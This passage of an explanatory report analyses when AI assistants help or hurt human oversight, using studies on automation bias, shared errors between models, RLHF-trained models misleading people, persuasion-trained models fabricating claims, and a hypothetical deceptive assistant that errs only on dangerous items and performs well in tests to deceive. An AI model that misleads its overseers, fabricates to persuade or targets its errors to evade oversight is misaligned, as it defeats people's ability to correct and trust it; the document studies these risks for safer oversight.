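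The researchers found these patterns by reading the transcripts afterwards and did not test a router based on them. Both judges were also weak. Two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so someone who called every transcript suspicious would have scored higher than either judge.

### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

A team that wants people to judge every case can use the AI's confidence to show them its predictions only when they are probably right. Researchers call this selective prediction and often evaluate it by simulation, assuming that people do as well when a prediction is hidden as they would without an AI.

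*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians and 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of them, or none. Each disease has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient.

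The clinicians judged three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each disease. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see a message that the model "defers to you" in place of unreliable scores. Three of the six cases contained at least one unreliable score. Between the unassisted and assisted cases, the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

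The table covers the 28 predictions that the researchers classed as unreliable, on which the AI was right only about 10% of the time.

| | No AI | Unreliable predictions shown | Unreliable predictions hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing the wrong predictions significantly lowered accuracy and increased both kinds of error. Hiding them brought unneeded treatments back to the original level but left missed treatments significantly above it. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, or that the scores still on the screen made the other diseases come to mind more easily. A fact-checker that gives verdicts on two claims but defers on a third could have the same effect, since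 a rater may concentrate on the first two.

Clinicians missed treatments at almost the same rate whether predictions were hidden or shown, so hiding them did not cause more misses. The harm appears only in comparison with working without AI, a weaker comparison because every clinician did the unassisted cases first. The paper also reports no direct test of the difference in accuracy between the two randomised groups.

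The figures are also not exactly consistent, because each row comes from a separate statistical model. With 41% of unneeded treatments given and 42% of needed ones missed, accuracy should be 58% or 59%, not 55%. For diagnosis, the study's planned main outcome, hiding the predictions raised accuracy from 53% to 62%, close to the 63% without AI. Missed diagnoses were still more common than without AI (46% against 39%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

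The other 107 predictions were 91% accurate, and clinicians in both groups saw them. Their treatment accuracy on these rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw everything and 83% in the other. Weighting the two sets by their size gives the overall effect of each policy:

- showing everything: (107 × 5 − 28 × 12)/135 = +1.5 points
- hiding unreliable predictions: (107 × 7 − 28 × 7)/135 = +4.1 points

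Part of the second figure may be luck, because both groups saw the same kind of help on the 107 predictions. If the gain on those predictions was 5 points in both groups, the benefit of hiding would be 2.5 points. Either way, hiding looks better than showing everything if all mistakes are equally bad. Jabbour and colleagues argue that missing a treatment may be worse than giving an unneeded one in these patients, which favours working without AI on the doubtful predictions.

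A real system would also be worse at choosing what to hide. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose, and deliberately included a few correct predictions, about 11% of those hidden. If Jain and colleagues had hidden every verdict with confidence of 62% or less, about 60% of the hidden verdicts would have been correct, and raters would still have seen 125 wrong ones.

Showing people the AI's confidence and letting them decide how much weight to give it avoids hiding anything. *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on high-stakes decisions, found that displayed confidence helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But in the fact-checking experiment, raters who saw a verdict with its confidence did slightly worse than unassisted raters on the cases the AI fact-checker got wrong.

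### Assistants that decline to answer

An assistant can also withhold help by declining to answer. Raters then see fewer wrong answers, so an assistant that answers fewer questions correctly can be the safer one to show them. In an invented example, one assistant answers 70% of questions correctly and 18% wrongly, and declines the rest. Another answers 50% correctly and only 5% wrongly, and declines the rest.

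| | Knows more, guesses often | Knows less, guesses seldom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 70% | 50% |
| Wrong answers | 18% | 5% |
| No answer | 12% | 45% |
| Error rate among the answers it gives | 20.5% | 9.1% |

The last row is the one to compare with the break-even rate, because a rater who gets no answer has nothing to follow. In the invented rating example, e\* is 11.1% if mistakes on the assistant's errors count three times as much as other mistakes. The more knowledgeable assistant would then do harm, and the other would help slightly. This assumes that raters who get no answer do as well as they would alone, but the clinicians' missed treatments give reason to doubt that.

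### Asking for the evaluator's judgment first

Evaluators can also give their own answer before they see the assistant's. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people before they automatically accept an AI's output. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in single decisions, such interventions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, but that the results depend on the setting. It cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, and they did worst among people less inclined to effortful thinking.

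Other kinds of forcing have worked better. Ghosh and colleagues had people answer short questions about an AI's plan for a writing task before they reviewed its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort, but participants thought they were helped more by questions about what would happen if a step changed. Asking both sets of questions had no clear benefit and may have been counterproductive, so more interruptions are not necessarily safer.

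People who judge first risk holding on to a wrong answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term "incorrect self-reliance" for cases where the person starts out wrong, the AI is right, and the person does not change the answer. This was very common among the dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues, who answered alone before seeing the AI's advice. They gave up a right answer 82 times after wrong advice, but kept a wrong answer about 1,250 times when the AI was right.

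That experiment had no group that saw the advice before answering, so it doesn't show how much of this stubbornness came from answering first and how much from the way the researchers scored the slider. A direct test would randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the same advice, and compare both groups with people who never saw it.

Such a test would need to report the gain and the loss separately, because the best choice depends on the assistant's error rate. Suppose that judging first reduces the loss on the assistant's errors by 10 points. On the low-confidence sentences in the fact-checking experiment, where the error rate was 39.5%, judging first would improve overall accuracy if the gain on correct verdicts fell by less than 6.5 points (0.395 × 10 / 0.605). Across all the sentences, where the error rate was 12.3%, the limit would be 1.4 points.

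Having evaluators judge first is therefore more likely to be worthwhile on the cases that routing sends to people. But if a team did this only on doubtful cases within a larger stream, evaluators would soon learn that a request for their own answer means the assistant is unsure. The request could then influence their answers just as the deferral message does.

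## When the assistant's errors are shared, rare or strategic

The calculations so far assume that the assistant's errors in a study resemble the ones evaluators will meet later. This is reasonable for a program that reads mammograms. Such a program misses faint or unusual tumours, but it has nothing in common with the disease and does not miss tumours on purpose. The assumption may fail for an AI that helps people oversee another AI, because the assistant may have learned the same falsehoods as the overseen model, or may itself be the system that people have reason to distrust. This is the strongest objection to applying the clinical method to AI oversight. Errors that the assistant shares with the overseen model, errors that training makes more convincing, and deliberate errors each affect the calculations differently.

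### Errors the assistant shares with the overseen model

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of text. If a false claim is common in that text, the overseen model may repeat it and the assistant may accept it. The rater then sees a mistake together with a fact-check that supports it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Take a set of false claims. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them as true, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

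p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose that the overseen model and the assistant each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, the assistant would accept 10% of the false claims that the overseen model accepts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, they would both be wrong on the same 4.2% of all false claims, so the assistant would accept 42% of the ones the overseen model accepts. That is far above the break-even error rate of 27.3% in the invented example of raters judging chatbot answers, although the assistant would look 90% accurate on false claims collected from elsewhere.

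The 0.36 is the average Gorbett and colleagues measured between models of the same family. They tested 15 open-weight models using probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect whether it treats a claim as true. The average between models of different families was 0.26, which would still give 33% in the example.

Choosing an assistant from another family barely reduced shared errors. With one kind of probe, pairs of models from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another kind, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and models with these error rates would have shared the rest by chance. A more accurate assistant may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family. However, the models in this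 study judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

Two larger studies suggest that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Random choice is a weak comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company or were similar in size.

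Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for the judged model's accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, though, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

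*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) shows how shared errors affect a judge that is only slightly stronger than the model it judges. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared two versions of an answer that another model had improved, one with a user's feedback and one without. It preferred the version with feedback in 80.8% of cases when the other model was the much weaker Qwen3-8B, but in only 54.6%, barely better than guessing, when the other model was Gemini 3 Flash. The judge also had difficulty detecting the problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed to fix.

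Using several assistants helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate logically. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Some of these items may have been ambiguous rather than difficult, because Kohli deliberately included many on which human annotators disagreed.

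*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a few wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern.

In *C2-Faith* (2026), however, three models looked for errors that researchers had inserted into chains of reasoning. The models mostly missed different errors, so together they could have detected over 98% of the inserted errors. But one of the three also reported errors in 29.6% of the unaltered chains, and a panel that reported every error flagged by any model would raise false alarms on at least that many.

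Researchers can find some shared errors without trusted answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. This check misses every case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and those errors are the most likely to mislead a rater.

The practical remedy is to measure the assistant's error rate on the overseen model's own mistakes. Jain and colleagues did this in effect, because their fact-checker judged sentences that an earlier Gemini model had written. Flaws that people insert into an output don't test the same thing, since the overseen model may not tend to make those mistakes. Shared errors may also increase L if raters take the assistant's agreement as independent confirmation, as people do in Amin and colleagues' model.

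### Errors that training makes more convincing

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they will approve of. A model can earn more approval by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Even when it is right more often, training tends to remove the mistakes that people notice and leave the others. The assistant's error rate can therefore fall while L rises.

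A higher L is not always bad. Suppose 50 of the assistant's 100 errors in the invented example are obvious and lower raters' accuracy by 25 points, while the other 50 are convincing and lower it by 55. The average loss is 40 points. The table shows two possible effects of further training.

| | Before training | Training removes 40 obvious errors | Training removes 20 errors and makes the rest convincing |
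| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant's error rate (e) | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Loss on its errors (L) | 40 points | 50 points | 55 points |
| Harm to overall accuracy (e × L) | 4.0 points | 3.0 points | 4.4 points |

In both cases e falls and L rises, but only the second makes the assistant's errors more harmful overall. A team that retrains its assistant therefore has to measure both e and L again.

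In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong outputs more convincing to people. Participants had three minutes to judge the model's answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program it had written. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs on items that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

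| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions: a model trained on human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 points |
| Story questions: a model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 points |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points |

The experiment had no unassisted group, but the change in L can still be estimated from the story questions. They were the same before and after training, so unassisted accuracy cancels out and L rose by about 24 points. The model's own accuracy barely changed, so this is evidence that L rose but not that e fell.

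*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later examined the original study's code and reported serious problems. The training setup cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could mainly learn to sound right.

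Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they did not see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human part of the study, and they agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The original numbers are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence of what happens when true answers and merely plausible ones earn the same reward. Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators face the same limits. This is a weak defence of cutting the stories that the model itself had to read, but a stronger defence of basing the reward on incomplete checking. Raters who cannot verify an output can only reward how convincing it looks, and these are the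 outputs for which they most need an assistant.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal cases and rewarded them almost entirely for how far they moved a juror towards conviction. When the juror began sceptical, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Combining penalties for misleading tactics with guidance on acceptable ones gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty.

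The juror was another AI model, so the experiment does not show that the fabrications would mislead people. The same model counted the fabrications, and may have missed some that had persuaded it as a juror. Shared errors can therefore also affect the measurement of persuasive errors.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring evaluators' shared errors on the kinds of output a trained model can produce. The same advice applies to L, because a value measured before training reflects mistakes the model may no longer make.

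### Errors where they matter most

Recchia and colleagues write that AI oversight is usually framed as a weaker but trusted judge overseeing a capable but untrusted model, sometimes with that model's own help. A deceptive assistant could be right on routine items and wrong on the few where an error would serve its aims. Its average error rate would then provide little reassurance, as the invented example shows.

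Suppose 50 of the 1,000 chatbot answers are dangerous and the assistant is wrong on 60% of those. It can still be wrong on only 10% of all the answers. As before, its help adds 15 points where it is right and removes 40 where it is wrong.

| | 50 dangerous answers | 950 other answers | All 1,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant wrong | 30 (60%) | 70 (7.4%) | 100 (10%) |
| Raters correct without help | 33 (66%) | 702 (73.9%) | 735 (73.5%) |
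| Raters correct with help | 24 (48%) | 806 (84.8%) | 830 (83.0%) |
| Change | −18 points | +10.9 points | +9.5 points |

The change on the dangerous answers is 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 40 = −18 points. Raters now misjudge 26 dangerous answers instead of 17, but the headline figures are the same as in the original example.

Even an assistant that isn't deceptive could make errors on dangerous answers if these are unusual or hard to judge. These ordinary errors have causes that researchers can study, such as missing knowledge, whereas a deceptive system's errors would depend on its aims.

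The assistant's overall error rate limits its error rate on dangerous items, but the limit is seldom useful. If the overall error rate is e and dangerous items make up a share d of the total, the assistant can be wrong on at most e/d of the dangerous items. With e at 10% and d at 5%, e/d is 200%, so the assistant could be wrong on every dangerous item. With d still at 5%, the overall error rate would have to be below 1.4% to guarantee that the error rate on dangerous items is below the break-even point of 27.3%.

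Researchers therefore have to estimate the error rate within the dangerous group, and a random sample won't contain enough dangerous cases to do that well. A random sample of 200 would include about ten. If the assistant were wrong on six of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from 26% to 88%, which barely includes the break-even rate. Showing that the error rate is below 1% would require about 300 dangerous cases with no errors.

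The team also has to identify dangerous answers independently of the assistant. If the team counts only the answers the assistant flags, it leaves out the dangerous ones the assistant missed.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserts faults into records of an AI agent's clinical work and separately counts how often AI judges miss the faults with the greatest potential for harm. This design would also suit studies of people working with an assistant, if teams added an unassisted group.

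Separating the dangerous items also lets a team calculate their break-even rate without weighting mistakes by harm, provided the mistakes within this group are about equally harmful. The team still needs to compare harms between the groups when it decides whether to use the assistant on everything. In the example, help prevents a net 104 mistakes on ordinary answers and adds nine on dangerous ones, so using it on everything is worthwhile only if a mistake on a dangerous answer is less than about 12 times as bad as one on an ordinary answer.

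Even a good estimate for the dangerous group holds in use only if the assistant behaves as it did in the test. Researchers can make this more likely for ordinary errors by testing realistic items. But a deceptive system may perform well in tests as part of its deception, so good results alone cannot establish a low error rate.

### Consultancy and debate

Researchers can study a dishonest assistant by assigning it the wrong answer to defend. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer to a question, and the researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time. A judge who doesn't know the correct answer then chooses one. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers. Comparing the two designs shows whether judges do better when a second AI challenges a misleading argument.

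According to Recchia and colleagues, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate in 2023. Khan and colleagues (2024) used the same design in their experiment, in which stronger models made judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with weaker language models and compared consultancy, debate and direct answers on many tasks. Their results show how AI judges respond to wrong arguments, but people may respond differently.

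Consultancy is a good way to measure L because it plants errors at random in half the cases. With an unassisted baseline, researchers can estimate both G and L.

Consultancy experiments cannot measure e, the consultant's error rate, because the researchers set it themselves. The same result is therefore compatible with the consultant raising or lowering accuracy in ordinary use. Suppose that judges are right 70% of the time alone, 88% after a correct argument and 40% after a wrong one, so G is 18 points and L is 30. With the consultant wrong half the time, the judges average 64% in the experiment, six points worse than alone. If people responded in the same way in ordinary use, the same consultant would raise their accuracy by 13.2 points if it were wrong on 10% of questions. If it were wrong on 60% of dangerous questions, it would lower their accuracy on those by 10.8 points.

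The measured L may also differ from its value in practice. An AI assigned to defend a wrong answer may do it badly, especially if its training rewarded truthful answers. Recchia and colleagues note that this design also does not test what happens when people know the model's real answer and expect it to be right.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) provides some evidence on how much expectations matter. Students discussed five questions with a chatbot and learned the correct answer after each conversation. A false argument on the fifth question moved their confidence towards the wrong answer by about 46 points if the chatbot had argued for the right answer on all of the first four, and by about 23 points if it had done so on only two. A consultancy experiment could therefore greatly understate the loss that a usually reliable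 assistant would cause. The comparison is rough, because the two groups had only 24 and 21 students.

Students could adjust their trust only because they learned the correct answers. In the version without feedback, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Oversight often provides no prompt feedback, so evaluators may keep trusting an assistant whatever its error rate. In that case, the fact that the assistant in a consultancy experiment is wrong half the time might do little to reduce L.

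Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. The AI then makes mistakes at its natural rate, so researchers can estimate e for those questions, but a good model will make few mistakes from which to estimate L. Roger, who introduced the term "open consultancy" in 2024, proposed also training the consultant to be convincing. That would be a harder test of L, because the consultant would be more like a model that training had made persuasive.

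In a debate over a two-answer question, the judge always receives one right and one wrong argument. Researchers therefore can't separate out the cases the assistant gets wrong unless they also record which answer the overseen model would have given, as Recchia and colleagues did when they showed people arguments for both sides. Debate relies on the truthful side having an advantage. Jones and colleagues found only a limited advantage, though their students heard one side at a time. If the debaters are copies of one model, they may also share a blind spot, and neither may be able to point out the flaw that decides the question.

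### Using L as a worst-case bound

Supporters of consultancy can reply that they don't need to know e. The change in accuracy from help is:

(1 − e)G − eL = G − e(G + L)

As long as G + L is positive, the change in accuracy is lowest when the assistant is always wrong, where it equals −L. Help therefore cannot lower accuracy by more than L at any error rate. In the invented example, raters could lose at most 40 points, even if the assistant were wrong on every dangerous answer.

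This bound is useful for choosing between kinds of help. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the loss was about 16 points for reasoning and verdicts, and plausibly no more than about 6 for search results with quotations. A team that didn't trust its estimate of the assistant's error rate on dangerous items could reasonably choose the quotations, even though they helped less when the fact-checker was right.

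The bound holds only for the kind of errors used to measure L. A deceptive assistant could be wrong on the items where people are easiest to mislead. In the earlier training example, the loss would be 55 points instead of the average of 40 if all the assistant's errors were of the convincing kind. A stronger model might be even more persuasive, as the consultants in Khan and colleagues' experiment were. The only limit on the loss that holds for every possible error is evaluators' unassisted accuracy, but it doesn't help a team choose an assistant because it is the same for all of them.

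Researchers can make the measured bound more trustworthy by using the strongest available model as a consultant, letting evaluators first work with it while it is reliable, and reporting L for the most misleading groups of items as well as the average. They would need to repeat the test for each new assistant. The bound would then reasonably estimate how much damage a known kind of misleading argument can do.

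A team that assumes the assistant is always wrong can't tell whether its help is worth using. Any assistant with a positive loss L fails under that assumption, including one that would greatly improve oversight because it rarely errs on dangerous items. To get those benefits, the team has to estimate the error rate e on dangerous items or limit the assistant to help whose loss the team could accept at any error rate.
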